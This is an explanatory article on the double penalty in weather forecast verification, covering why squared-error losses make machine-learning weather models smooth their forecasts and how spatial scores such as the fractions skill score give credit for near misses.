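# The double penalty in forecast verification, and loss functions that separate amplitude from phase errors

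## How squared error scores a misplaced feature

The double penalty is a problem in forecast verification, the practice of checking weather forecasts against the weather that followed. Most verification scores are pointwise, meaning that they compare the forecast with the truth at each location and average the results. Such a score penalizes a forecast twice if it has a storm of the right strength in slightly the wrong place, once for the miss where the storm was and once for the false alarm where the forecast put it. A forecast with no storm is penalized only for the miss. Errors in time have the same effect, since a front that is forecast to arrive three hours late is in the wrong place for those three hours. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) traces the term to a 2008 article by Ebert, but meteorologists knew of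 the problem earlier, and Hoffman and colleagues proposed separating displacement errors from amplitude errors in 1995.

### Forecasts, truth and scores

A weather model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and computes variables such as temperature, wind and humidity for each. A deterministic forecast is a single predicted state of the weather for each starting state, with no statement of uncertainty. The best-known example is the single high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), long called HRES. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* replaced that name with "Ensemble Control Forecast" in May 2026, but most of the literature still uses HRES.

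Verifiers score a forecast by comparing it with data they treat as the truth. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by a World Meteorological Organization working group, lists rain gauges, thermometers, satellite data and analyses as sources. An analysis is a gridded best estimate of the actual weather, which a forecasting centre makes by combining observations with a short model forecast. A reanalysis is an analysis made afterwards, for many past years, with one consistent system. All of these sources contain errors, which verifiers mostly ignore. According to the guide, this is tolerable as long as the errors are much smaller than those of the forecast.

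Write f for the forecast value in a cell, y for the true value and N for the number of cells. The two commonest scores are then

MSE = (1/N) × the sum of (f − y)² over all cells

MAE = (1/N) × the sum of |f − y| over all cells

MSE is the mean squared error and MAE the mean absolute error. The root-mean-square error, RMSE, is the square root of MSE, so it has the same units as the forecast, such as degrees or millimetres. Lower is better for all three. Squaring gives large errors far more weight. In the guide's example, ten daily temperature forecasts have an MAE of 2.8°C and an RMSE of 3.2°C. The worst forecast was off by 6°C, which accounts for 36 of the 100 squared degrees of total squared error, but only 6 of the 28 degrees of total absolute error.

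### Ten cells and one storm

Put ten grid cells in a row. In truth 10 mm of rain falls in cell 3 and none anywhere else.

Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in cell 3 of a row of ten cells and the other cells stay dry. A perfect forecast has an MSE of 0. A forecast that puts the 10 mm in cell 4 is 10 mm too dry in cell 3 and 10 mm too wet in cell 4, so its MSE is (100 + 100)/10 = 20. A forecast of no rain is wrong only in cell 3, and its MSE is 100/10 = 10. A blurred forecast, with 5 mm in each of cells 3 and 4, is off by 5 mm in both, and its MSE is (25 + 25)/10 = 5. A forecast that puts the 10 mm in cell 8, five cells away, has two errors of 10 mm, so its MSE is 20, the same as for cell 4.

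| Forecast | MSE (mm²) | MAE (mm) | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storm one cell off | 20 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Storm five cells off | 20 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No storm | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 mm in the true cell and 5 mm next to it | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Hits, misses and false alarms count cells with at least 1 mm of rain.*

So a near miss scores twice as badly as a forecast of no storm. Once the forecast storm and the real one no longer overlap, the distance between them doesn't affect the score, although anyone issuing a flood warning would much rather be one cell out than five. Blurring the storm into a uniform drizzle of 1 mm in all ten cells gives a forecast that is useless in practice, but its MSE of 9 is better than that of either the near miss or the dry forecast.

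Mean absolute error (MAE) reduces this problem but does not remove it. The misplaced storm has an MAE of 2, and the dry and blurred forecasts both have 1. Any equal amount of rain in cells 3 and 4, from 0 to 10 mm each, gives exactly 1, because each millimetre added to both cells reduces the error in cell 3 by as much as it increases the error in cell 4. Blurring therefore scores no better than a dry forecast, and the drizzle scores worse than either, at 1.8. But the near miss still has twice the error of a dry forecast, and Haiden and Lledó (2023) use this case to introduce the problem at ECMWF in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*.

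Counting events also penalises the misplaced storm twice. Each cell is a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct "no", depending on whether the forecast and observed rain reach a threshold, say 1 mm. The misplaced storm has a miss and a false alarm, while the dry forecast has only a miss. The blurred forecast has a hit and a false alarm, but at a threshold of 8 mm it has no hit, since it contains no heavy rain anywhere. *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, by Goeber and Wilson of the Met Office, gives a similar example on a square of nine boxes, with one forecast that puts the rain in the wrong box and another that spreads it over four. It scores them with the equitable threat score, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms after a correction for lucky hits. At 1 mm the spread-out forecast gets 0.16 and the misplaced one −0.06,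 even though the spread-out forecast has rain in four times as many boxes as the observations do and no box reaches 4 mm.

Haiden and Lledó think the misplaced storm is the better forecast, at least for small displacements, because a forecaster would look at the neighbouring cells before issuing a warning. Goeber and Wilson say it depends on the user. Someone whom an unannounced shower would seriously harm may prefer the forecast that spreads light rain widely. Users for whom false alarms are more harmful may prefer the sharp one, as will anyone who needs to know that heavy rain is possible. The World Meteorological Organization guide distinguishes more generally between a forecast's quality (how closely it matches what happened) and its value (how much it helps somebody decide). Its example is a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots, which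 would score poorly on most standard measures but might be very useful to a public forecaster.

### How far is too far?

The storm in the ten-cell example covers only one cell, which makes the double penalty look more general than it is. If the rain covers four cells instead, still at 10 mm each, a forecast displaced by one cell is wrong only at the two edges. Its MSE is 20, against 40 for a dry forecast. The MSE rises to 40 at a displacement of two cells, matching the dry forecast, then to 60 at three cells and 80 at four or more, where the forecast and observed rain no longer overlap. The double penalty therefore applies in full only when the displacement is at least as large as the feature, so it matters much more for showers, squall lines and narrow fronts than for a high-pressure system the size of a continent.

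Pressure and temperature vary more smoothly than rain, so they are more naturally described as waves. The amplitude A of a simple wave is the height of its crests above the average, and its wavelength is the distance from one crest to the next. Its phase is the position of its crests, expressed as an angle, with 360° equal to one wavelength. A forecast wave has an amplitude error if its crests are too low, and a phase error if they are the right height but in the wrong places. Any field on the globe is a sum of wave patterns. Meteorologists label each pattern by its total wavenumber k, and its wavelength is about 40,000 km divided by k. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit of a quarter-degree grid, the usual one for current machine-learning models, at about k = 720, or a wavelength of 55 km.

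For a forecast wave with the right amplitude and a phase error φ, the average over a full wavelength is

MSE = A²(1 − cos φ)

When the forecast and observed waves have the same amplitude A and differ in phase by φ, their squares each contribute A²/2 to the mean squared error (MSE), and their product contributes −A² cos φ. A flat forecast has an MSE of A²/2, which equals that of the displaced wave when cos φ = ½, a phase error of 60° or one sixth of a wavelength. Beyond that, the flat forecast has the lower MSE. At half a wavelength, where forecast crests coincide with observed troughs, the displaced wave's MSE is four times that of the flat forecast.

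The error from a given displacement therefore depends on the wavelength. A displacement of 100 km is a phase error of 9° for a wave 4,000 km long, and gives a mean squared error of about 0.01A². For a wave 400 km long, it is a phase error of 90° and gives a mean squared error of A², twice that of leaving the wave out. Goeber and Wilson find a similar result when they add a short pulse, representing a frontal band, to a long wave. Once the displacement exceeds about a fifth of the short wavelength, a forecast without the pulse has the lower RMSE. The exact break-even point varies with the shape of the feature and with the score. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) provides artificial fields for studying it, in which a bell-shaped event moves away from the observed one until a forecast of no event scores better.

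A model that keeps producing realistic weather will eventually score worse than a forecast that always repeats the climatological average. At a long enough lead time (how far ahead a forecast applies), its highs and lows no longer bear any relation to the real ones. A user guide by ECMWF (2015) shows that its RMSE then levels off 41% above that of the climatological forecast. The ratio of the two RMSEs is the square root of two because the model's MSE is twice as large, as in the ten-cell example, where it was 20 against 10.

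### Finer grids and disappointing scores

The double penalty became a practical problem in the 1990s, when computers had become fast enough to run regional models with cells a few kilometres wide. The maps looked far more like real weather, but the scores often did not improve to match.

The University of Washington ran one of the most closely studied of these systems, a regional model called MM5, over the mountains and coasts of the Pacific Northwest. Its value was disputed from the start because few observations from the North Pacific were available to initialize the forecasts. Cliff Mass, who led the work, said in the University of Washington's *The world's most detailed weather system gives forecasters a dramatic view* (1997) that some colleagues would rather have used the computing time for an ensemble of coarser forecasts. He acknowledged that "all the resolution in the world is not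 going to help you" if the model had the Pacific wind coming from the wrong direction.

Mass, Ovens and colleagues (2001), in *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts*, evaluated two years of these real-time forecasts over western Washington at grid spacings of 36, 12 and 4 km. They interpolated each forecast to the observation sites and computed conventional scores there. Going from 36 to 12 km clearly improved the forecasts of rain, temperature and wind. Going from 12 to 4 km improved temperature and wind only slightly, and the rain scores generally got worse, although forecasts of heavy rain on windward slopes seemed to improve. Sea-level pressure hardly changed with resolution. The full article, *Does increasing horizontal resolution produce more skillful forecasts* (2002), published in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*, includes a case study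 in which the 4 km forecast had more realistic structures and amplitudes than the coarser ones, but the traditional scores did not show this because the forecast had a small timing error.

The double penalty does not explain all of the disappointing result. The 4 km model also produced too much rain on windward slopes and crests, and a score that forgave displacements would still penalize that error. *MM5 precipitation verification over the Pacific Northwest during the 1997-99 cool seasons*, a companion study of rainfall at more than 250 sites, argued that errors in the large-scale flow hurt fine-grid forecasts most, so it excluded cases in which the model's winds disagreed too much with weather balloons. Skill rose at every grid spacing, but the 4 km forecasts still had larger RMSE than the 12 km ones at many rainfall thresholds. Misplacement inherited from the large-scale flow was evidently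 only part of the problem. *Refining horizontal grid spacing for storm-scale forecasts* adds two other possible causes: starting data too coarse for the grid, and errors at the scale of single storms that double in about an hour.

The double penalty can hide a real improvement, and it becomes more severe as grids get finer. In *Ultra-High Resolution Simulations of the Columbia Gorge*, Sharp and Mass simulated a cold wind event of December 2000 with grid cells as small as 444 m. The simulation visibly improved with each refinement. But the fine grid could now represent narrow zones of strong wind and temperature contrast, where a slight error of timing or position could make a superior forecast look like a complete failure. ECMWF met the same difficulty two decades later, when it began testing global forecasts at 4.5 km instead of 9 km. It is also hard to work out how much of a bad score comes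 from location errors because, as *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification* points out, they are always mixed with errors of intensity and the model's systematic biases.

### From score to training target

For a physics-based model, the double penalty mainly affects evaluation. It may lead people to reject a good upgrade, but it does not change the existing model's forecasts. The model solves equations for the motion of air and water, and those equations produce sharp fronts and storms even when the storms are in the wrong grid cell.

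A machine-learning model learns from past weather instead of solving physical equations. Training adjusts its millions of numbers step by step to reduce a chosen measure of error, called the loss. Most of the deterministic models that rivalled ECMWF's physics-based forecasts from 2023 onwards, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, used MSE or something close to it as the loss. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) argues that the double penalty then pushes the model towards blurred forecasts. If a storm will drop 10 mm on one of two cells and the model cannot know which, forecasting 5 mm in each gives a lower squared error on average than forecasting 10 mm in one and none in the other.

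This is hard to detect from the scores. ECMWF noted in 2013 that relatively inactive forecasting systems can have a smaller RMSE regardless of their real skill. Centres now run smooth machine-learning models beside sharp physics-based ones, and *Forecast verification using information and noise* describes the two as hard to compare because most scores depend on the amount of variation in a forecast as well as its skill.

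## Why training on squared error blurs a forecast

Starting states that look alike to a machine-learning model can lead to different weather, but a deterministic model gives only one forecast for each state. When training minimizes mean squared error over many past cases, the best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes.

In the ten-cell example, suppose the storm is equally likely to hit cell 3 or cell 4. A sharp forecast of 10 mm in cell 3 has an MSE of 0 if it is right and 20 if it is wrong. Its average is 10, the same as a dry forecast. A forecast of 5 mm in each of the two cells has an MSE of 5 either way, even though that outcome cannot happen.

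The blend with the lowest expected MSE depends on how likely the storm is in each cell. If the chance is 90% for cell 3 and 10% for cell 4, the best forecast is 9 mm in cell 3 and 1 mm in cell 4. Its expected MSE is 1.8, compared with 2 for putting all 10 mm in cell 3. If all ten cells are equally likely, the best forecast is 1 mm in every cell, with an MSE of 9, compared with an average of 18 for putting all 10 mm in one cell.

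### The average of all possible outcomes

Take a single cell, and let m be the average of the outcomes that are still possible there and v their variance. The expected squared error of a forecast f is

v + (f − m)²

The forecast does not affect v, and the second term is zero when f = m. So the forecast with the lowest expected MSE is the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes still possible given what is known at forecast time. This applies to each cell separately, and the resulting map need not look like real weather.

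This result holds for any type of model. Giving some variables more weight than others, as most weather models do, does not prevent the blurring. The German weather service's AICON model, for example, multiplies squared errors in pressure by 15 and those in wind by 0.1 (*AICON*, 2026). Each weighted term is still smallest when the forecast equals that variable's conditional mean, so the weights matter only where the model cannot match all the means at once.

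A realistic forecast, drawn at random from the possible outcomes, has an expected squared error of 2v, twice that of the conditional mean. The same factor of two separates the sharp guess from the best blend in the two-cell case (10 against 5) and the ten-cell case (18 against 9). A model that produces realistic weather at every scale incurs this doubled MSE wherever the weather is unpredictable.

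The conditional mean also varies less than the weather. Over many forecasts, the weather's variance equals the variance of the conditional mean plus the average variance that remains unpredictable. The forecast that minimizes MSE therefore lacks exactly this unpredictable variance. Garg and colleagues prove this separately for each total wavenumber. Small features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so the loss of variance should begin at the finest scales and spread to coarser ones as lead time increases.

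Training on mean absolute error instead favors the median of the possible outcomes, but this doesn't prevent smoothing. If the storm is equally likely in three cells, each stays dry two times out of three. The median is then zero in every cell, so the forecast that minimizes the expected absolute error has no storm. Subich and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GraphCast on mean absolute error and another on MSE. Both smoothed the fine scales too much, although the copy trained on mean absolute error was moderately sharper at wavelengths between about 250 and 1,250 km.

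### How much variation to keep

The conditional mean is the ideal forecast, and no real model reaches it exactly. Subich and colleagues give a version of the argument that applies to an imperfect model. Measure the forecast and the truth as departures from their averages, and choose units in which the truth has a variance of 1. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecast and r its correlation with the truth. Expanding the squared difference gives three terms: the forecast's variance s², the truth's variance 1, and minus twice their covariance, which is sr. So

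MSE = s² + 1 − 2sr = (s − r)² + 1 − r²

For a given correlation r, the MSE is lowest when the forecast's standard deviation is r times that of the real weather (s = r). At a correlation of 0.8, the forecast with the lowest MSE has 0.8 times the standard deviation of the real weather, and so 64% of its variance.

| Correlation r | MSE with realistic variation (s = 1) | MSE with the best variation (s = r) | Share of true variance kept |
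|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

A flat forecast (s = 0) has an MSE of 1 whatever the correlation, so a forecast with realistic variation beats it only if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.8, smoothing lowers the MSE by a tenth and the RMSE by about 5%, but it removes more than a third of the forecast's variance and doesn't predict the weather any better.

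The r in this formula is the correlation the model achieves. It can be low because the atmosphere is unpredictable at that scale, or because the model has not learned to predict the part that is predictable. Training on MSE suppresses the variation in both cases, so the amount of blur in a trained model's forecasts does not measure how unpredictable the atmosphere is.

Forecasts in other fields flatten in the same way. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose forecasting models to predict hourly returns for 1,000 US stocks, and the predictions were almost flat. When they predicted the same stocks' trading volume, which is much more predictable, the flattening largely disappeared. They also prove that when a forecast is scaled to minimize squared error, its amplitude relative to the truth equals the absolute value of its correlation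 with the truth, which is the s = r result again. When they instead trained models only to maximize correlation across stocks, nothing constrained the amplitude, and the forecasts were more than 20 times too large.

### Why small features go first

A model trained on MSE does not have to choose between forecasting a wave at full strength and leaving it out. It can also keep part of the wave. If the true amplitude is A, the forecast amplitude B and the phase error p, the expected MSE is

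A²/2 + B²/2 − AB × (the average of cos p)

This is lowest when B equals A times the average of cos p. If the phase errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of d radians, that average is exp(−d²/2), so the best forecast keeps that fraction of the true amplitude.

Suppose that the position of every wave is uncertain by 100 km (one standard deviation) and that nothing else about it is uncertain. The best amplitude then depends heavily on the wavelength:

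| Wavelength | Phase uncertainty | Amplitude kept | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 9° | 99% | 98% |
| 1,000 km | 36° | 82% | 67% |
| 400 km | 90° | 29% | 8% |
| 200 km | 180° | under 1% | almost none |

The same 100 km uncertainty leaves a continental-scale pattern almost intact but erases a 200 km one. Real forecasts also misjudge the strength and shape of features, which lowers the correlation further, so these figures probably understate the blurring.

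To illustrate the effect of scale, Garg and colleagues say that a 50 km displacement produces 1,600 times as much squared error at wavenumber 200 as at wavenumber 5. They get this ratio, (200/5)², by replacing 1 − cos p with the small-angle approximation p²/2 in the formula for the MSE of a displaced wave, A²(1 − cos p). But 50 km is a quarter of a wavelength at wavenumber 200, so the phase error is 90°, which is too large for the approximation. The exact MSE there is A². At wavenumber 5, the phase error is 2.25° and the MSE is about 0.00077A², so the true ratio is about 1,300. The approximation gets worse for larger displacements because the MSE of a displaced wave can never exceed 2A². At 100 km, the exact ratio is about 650, but the approximation still gives 1,600.

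Garg and colleagues' threshold for suppressing a feature needs a larger correction. They put it at a position uncertainty of about half the feature's wavelength, but for a known displacement, a full-strength wave and a flat forecast have equal squared error at one sixth of a wavelength. If the displacement instead follows a bell curve, the full-strength wave has the larger expected squared error once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.19 wavelengths. The best amplitude falls smoothly as the uncertainty grows, so there is no sharp cutoff for dropping the feature. The general argument still holds, and blurring should set in at smaller position errors than they suggest.

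### GraphCast during training

The s = r result can be checked while a model is learning. Subich and colleagues did this with a coarse version of GraphCast, which had a 1° grid (cells roughly 110 km wide) and was trained on MSE. For temperature about 1.5 km above sea level, at wavenumber 100 (a wavelength of about 400 km), they computed the amplitude ratio, which is the forecast's standard deviation divided by the true one, and the coherence, which is the correlation between forecast and truth. These correspond to s and r, so they should be equal in a model that minimizes MSE.

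GraphCast started with random outputs, and after a rapid adjustment the two curves stayed close together for the rest of training on six-hour forecasts. The model first smoothed 400 km features strongly, then recovered part of their amplitude as its coherence improved, which means it learned to suppress these features faster than it learned to predict them. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the formula has no adjustable constant and the curves agreed in level as well as direction, but it covers only one variable at one wavelength in one model.

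### Ten models compared

Garg and colleagues looked for the same effect in ten published models. They ran each model from 30 start dates between 2021 and 2024, covering all four seasons, and used ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, as both the starting data and the truth. Seven were trained on some form of MSE: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, FengWu, Aurora, SFNO and ECMWF's AIFS. The other three were trained with losses for ensembles or random samples. For each model, the researchers divided the forecast's energy (its variance) at each wavenumber by that of ERA5.

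After one day the ratios were close to 1 out to about wavenumber 150. Garg and colleagues report that the ratio fell below 0.5 near wavenumber 80 (a wavelength of 500 km) by day 5, and near wavenumber 30 (about 1,300 km) by day 15. All seven MSE-trained models showed the deficit, while the other three kept their fine-scale energy. The seven have little in common in their architectures, and the most obvious thing they share is the loss.

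Garg and colleagues infer from the day-5 figure that positions were uncertain by 250 km or more, but that estimate relies on the half-wavelength threshold. A forecast with half the true energy has 71% of the true amplitude. For that amplitude, the bell-curve formula gives a position uncertainty of only about 0.13 wavelengths, or 65 km, if position is the only source of error.

The survey has several weaknesses as a test of the loss. The models differed in training data, time step and training procedure as well as in loss, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences. FuXi and FengWu also became unstable in long forecasts, with large drifts in their total kinetic energy, so smoothing alone does not explain their day-15 spectra. The survey left out physics-based models, so it has no baseline for how much energy a forecast loses without MSE training. It also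 did not measure the unpredictable variance independently. It therefore supports the prediction that the deficit grows with wavenumber and lead time, but not the stronger claim that the deficit equals the unpredictable variance.

Wavenumber 80 is also only a rough figure, not a cutoff common to the seven models. It comes from geopotential height at 500 hPa (around 5.5 km altitude). Elsewhere the survey reports the highest wavenumber at which each model's energy ratio still reaches 0.5. For this variable, AIFS and SFNO score the maximum of 300 at day 5. For wind at the same level, the values range from about 15 for FengWu to 300 for FuXi, with GraphCast at about 273. The mismatch may arise because a curve that drops below 0.5 and later climbs back above it would get a high value on this measure.

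Other evaluations differ from the survey on this variable. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a widely used benchmark, found that machine-learning models tended to have too much small-scale energy in 500 hPa geopotential, and more of it at longer lead times. Other variables lost energy, as the theory predicts. Geopotential has very little fine-scale energy, so a little model noise could outweigh the smoothing. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) examined wind energy at 500 hPa and found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather lost fine-scale energy by days 5 and 10, but FuXi gained it, possibly as grid-point noise. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment focused on the South Asian monsoon, found too little energy in almost all models, even at short lead times. MSE training therefore usually smooths forecasts, but not always. The theory describes the best possible forecast, and a model running on its own output for days can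 drift from it toward too much or too little energy.

The ten-model survey has four authors. Three work for a trading subsidiary of the energy company RWE, which also supplied computing resources, and the fourth works for Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Neither company developed any of the ten models, but the authors ran them all with software from NVIDIA, which developed three of them (SFNO, FourCastNet 3 and Atlas).

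Weather centres provide a separate check. For a project supported by the World Meteorological Organization, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, collected 122 ten-day forecasts per model, started every three days through 2024. They compared physics-based models with six machine-learning models trained on MSE. At day 10, all six machine-learning models had much too little wind energy about 10 km above the ground at wavelengths shorter than 2,000 km, while most of the physics-based models had about the right amount. This shows that ten-day forecasts do not have to be smooth, which makes the comparison stronger on that point than the ten-model survey.

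### Longer rollouts, smoother forecasts

Most of these models forecast a few hours at a time and reach longer lead times by rollout, feeding each output back in as input. Developers often train over a rollout too, scoring every step, because this lowers the error of forecasts several days ahead, but it also makes the blurring worse.

Forecast errors grow little in six hours, so the conditional mean of a six-hour forecast is nearly as sharp as real weather. The conditional mean three days ahead is much smoother. When the loss includes the three-day error, training has to adjust the same network to reduce the error at both lead times. Smoothing early then lowers the later error, because a small feature that the model removes at hour 6 cannot be in the wrong place at hour 72. In the final phase of GraphCast's training, Subich and colleagues saw forecasts at longer lead times become smoother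 as the rollout grew from one step to twelve, or 72 hours.

The timing of the smoothing in trained models fits this account. In *WeatherBench 2*, most of the machine-learning models lost small-scale variation between six hours and three days into the forecast, after which their spectra stayed roughly constant. *WeatherBench 2* attributes this to models that "optimize their blurring" for the lead times on which they trained. Pangu-Weather produces its longer forecasts mainly with a network that steps forward 24 hours at a time. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) found that Pangu-Weather lost most of its fine detail in the first 24 hours. The paper put the model's effective resolution, the finest scale at which it still behaved realistically, at 500–700 km, although its grid cells are only about 28 km wide.

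The most direct experiment is in *AICON*, from the German weather service, which compares two versions of a model with a 52 km grid. One was trained only on single three-hour forecasts. The other started from that trained model and continued for 10,000 more training steps with a 24-hour rollout of eight three-hour forecasts. In 24-hour forecasts for July 2025, the rollout version had less kinetic energy at wavelengths between about 800 and 150 km. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the rollout version also trained for longer, but the architecture, data and form of loss were the same.

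In June 2025, the rollout version had a lower RMSE than ICON, the service's physics-based model, for most upper-air variables in the tropics and the northern hemisphere. The service still trained its operational 13 km model without rollout, to preserve fine detail. That model, in full operation since March 2026, has a mixed record against ICON on RMSE and is clearly worse on geopotential. Leaving out rollout did not remove the smoothing, because some small features are unpredictable even over a three-hour step. AICON still has less energy than ICON at wavelengths below about 250 km. In April 2026, it forecast a weaker Typhoon Sinlaku than ICON did, and ICON's forecasts were already weaker than the real storm.

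Of the six machine-learning models that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared, AICON kept the most energy across a broad range of scales. They attribute this mainly to training without rollout and partly to its finer grid and training data. AICON's errors also grew fastest. The China Meteorological Administration's model, which was fine-tuned on the errors of its forecasts out to day 10, was at the other extreme. It was short of energy even at wavelengths of 8,000 km, and its output resembled an ensemble average. Beyond day 7, it also had the lowest RMSE of all the models for 500 hPa temperature.

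## Verification scores that give credit for near misses

Spatial verification scores compare patterns on the map instead of individual cells, so a forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place can score better than one with no storm. Neighbourhood scores compare forecast and observed rain in the area around each cell. Field deformation methods measure how much warping would turn the forecast map into the observed one. Object scores identify separate rain areas and compare their properties, and transport distances measure how far the forecast rain would have to move to match the observed rain.

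Most of these methods need a gap-free map of observed rain. Rain gauges are too sparse for that, so verifiers use radar, satellite estimates or a short model forecast.

### Counting rain in a window

The most widely used neighbourhood score is the fractions skill score (FSS), which Roberts and Lean introduced in 2008. To compute it, choose a rainfall threshold and mark every cell that reaches it, in both the forecast and the observations. Then centre a window on each cell and work out what fraction of the cells inside it have a mark. Call this fraction F for the forecast and O for the observations. The score is

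FSS = 1 − [the sum of (F − O)²] / [the sum of F² + the sum of O²]

A perfect forecast scores 1. The score is 0 if no window contains both forecast and observed rain.

In the ten-cell example, the real storm is in cell 3 and the near-miss forecast puts it in cell 4. This forecast scores 0 with a window of one cell. Widening the window to three cells makes O 1/3 in cells 2, 3 and 4, and F 1/3 in cells 3, 4 and 5. O and F differ only in cells 2 and 5, so the numerator is 2/9, the denominator is 6/9 and the FSS is 0.67. The forecast that puts the storm five cells off still scores 0 with the three-cell window.

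| Forecast | FSS, one cell, 1 mm | FSS, three cells, 1 mm | FSS, three cells, 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm one cell off | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Storm five cells off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No storm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 mm in the true cell and 5 mm next to it | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0 |

The near miss now scores better than the dry forecast, but at 1 mm the blurred forecast still scores better than the near miss. The blurred forecast's lack of heavy rain shows up only at the 8 mm threshold. Anyone using the FSS to compare a smooth model with a sharp one therefore needs several thresholds, including high ones.

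*Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) shows the same pattern in real forecasts. It compares Nested-EAGLE, a machine-learning model trained with an MSE loss, with HRRR, the physics-based model from which it learned to forecast weather over the United States. HRRR had the higher FSS for rain at every threshold except the lowest, 1–2 mm in six hours, where Nested-EAGLE was slightly ahead. The paper attributes Nested-EAGLE's lower scores to the MSE loss.

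The window width also determines how large a displacement can still earn credit. For a one-cell storm displaced by d cells, away from the edges of the map, the FSS is 1 − d/n once the window width n exceeds d. It reaches 0.5 when the window is twice as wide as the displacement. Verifiers often take 0.5 as the lower limit for a useful forecast, and the smallest window width at which the FSS reaches 0.5 as the finest useful scale.

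In *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF*, Lledó, Haiden and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to HRES forecasts of daily rain over Europe. In December 2019, forecasts of at least 1 mm were useful at nearly all scales up to 200 km and nearly all lead times up to ten days. In June, they stopped being useful after eight or nine days. At 20 mm, the winter forecasts had some skill only over large areas and a few days ahead, and the summer forecasts had little skill. Widening the window from one cell to three by three usually raised the score substantially, which suggests that many of the errors were small displacements.

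They also used the FSS to compare 9 km and 4.5 km forecasts of cloud during storm Ciara in February 2020. In the cold air behind the front, the 4.5 km model produced smaller clouds. The two forecasts scored about the same there at the grid scale, but the 4.5 km forecast scored better in larger windows. Along the front, the 9 km forecast scored better at every scale because the 4.5 km model made the front too wide. One storm isn't enough to decide which grid is better, but the comparison shows that the FSS can reward fine detail and still penalize errors such as the widened front.

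A model that forecasts rain too often gets a lower FSS even if its storms are in the right places. Verifiers can remove this effect by marking, say, the wettest 5% of cells in each map instead of every cell above a fixed amount. But halving all the forecast rain then leaves the score unchanged, so they have to check intensity separately. The FSS was also hard to compute for the whole globe, where cells vary in size and spacing, until *Smoothing and spatial verification of global fields* (Skok and Kosovelj, 2024) introduced two faster ways of averaging over windows on a sphere.

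### The remaining reward for smoothing

Since the FSS compares fractions by their squared difference, it might be expected to reward smoothing as MSE does. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, worked out how much. Let m be the forecast's event frequency divided by the observed one, s the standard deviation of the forecast fractions divided by that of the observed fractions, and r the correlation between the two sets of fractions. Let C be the standard deviation of the observed fractions divided by their mean. C shrinks as the window grows. Then

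FSS = 2(m + srC²) / [1 + m² + C²(1 + s²)]

The Brier divergence skill score (BDnSS), which Stein and Stoop introduced in 2024, also uses the squared differences between fractions. It divides them by the squared differences for a fixed reference forecast, such as climatology, whereas the denominator of the FSS depends on the forecast being scored. For a given correlation, the BDnSS is highest when s = r, which is also where MSE is lowest.

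When r = 0.5, C = 1 and the event frequency is right, a forecast with realistic variation has an FSS of 0.75. Reducing its variation by about a third raises the FSS to its maximum of 0.77. If the reference is a realistic but unrelated forecast, halving the variation raises the BDnSS from 0.50 to 0.63. Antonio puts the gains at this correlation at no more than about 0.01 for the FSS and about 0.1 for the BDnSS, a tenfold difference. By the formula, the FSS gain is 0.02 when C = 1, so the difference there is closer to fivefold. That is still large, and the FSS is clearly the safer of the two for comparing smooth and sharp models when both have the right event frequency.

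In small windows, where C is large, the FSS is highest when the forecast varies about as much as the observations. In very large windows, it behaves like the BDnSS and is highest at s = r. Widening the window to allow for larger displacements therefore also brings back the reward for smoothing, although the correlation usually rises too, which reduces that reward.

With r = 0.5, C = 1 and realistic variation, the FSS is highest for a model that forecasts rain about 30% too often, a weakness the BDnSS lacks. Antonio therefore recommends using percentile thresholds with the FSS, and using the BDnSS where percentiles make no sense, as with events that either happen or don't. His analysis changes one property of the forecast at a time, whereas real smoothing changes the frequency, variation and correlation together, so these figures describe how the scores behave but don't predict how much a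 particular model would gain.

### Warping one map into the other

The FSS gives credit for a near miss without measuring the distance. *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors* (Hoffman et al., 1995) splits the error into a displacement, an amplification and a residual. If a forecast has 8 mm in cell 4 and the truth is 10 mm in cell 3, the displacement is one cell, the amplification needed is a factor of 1.25, and the residual is zero.

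Displacement is hard to find on a real map. The displacement and amplitude score (DAS) of Keil and Craig estimates it with an image-matching algorithm. *A Technique for the Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Han and Szunyogh, 2018) describes the algorithm step by step. It averages both maps into coarse blocks and shifts each forecast block by at most one block in each direction, to wherever the observed amount is most similar. It then repeats this with blocks half as wide each time, until the blocks are single pixels. This produces a map of arrows that show how each pixel moved. The average length of the arrows gives the displacement error, and the difference that remains between the shifted forecast and the observations gives the amplitude error.

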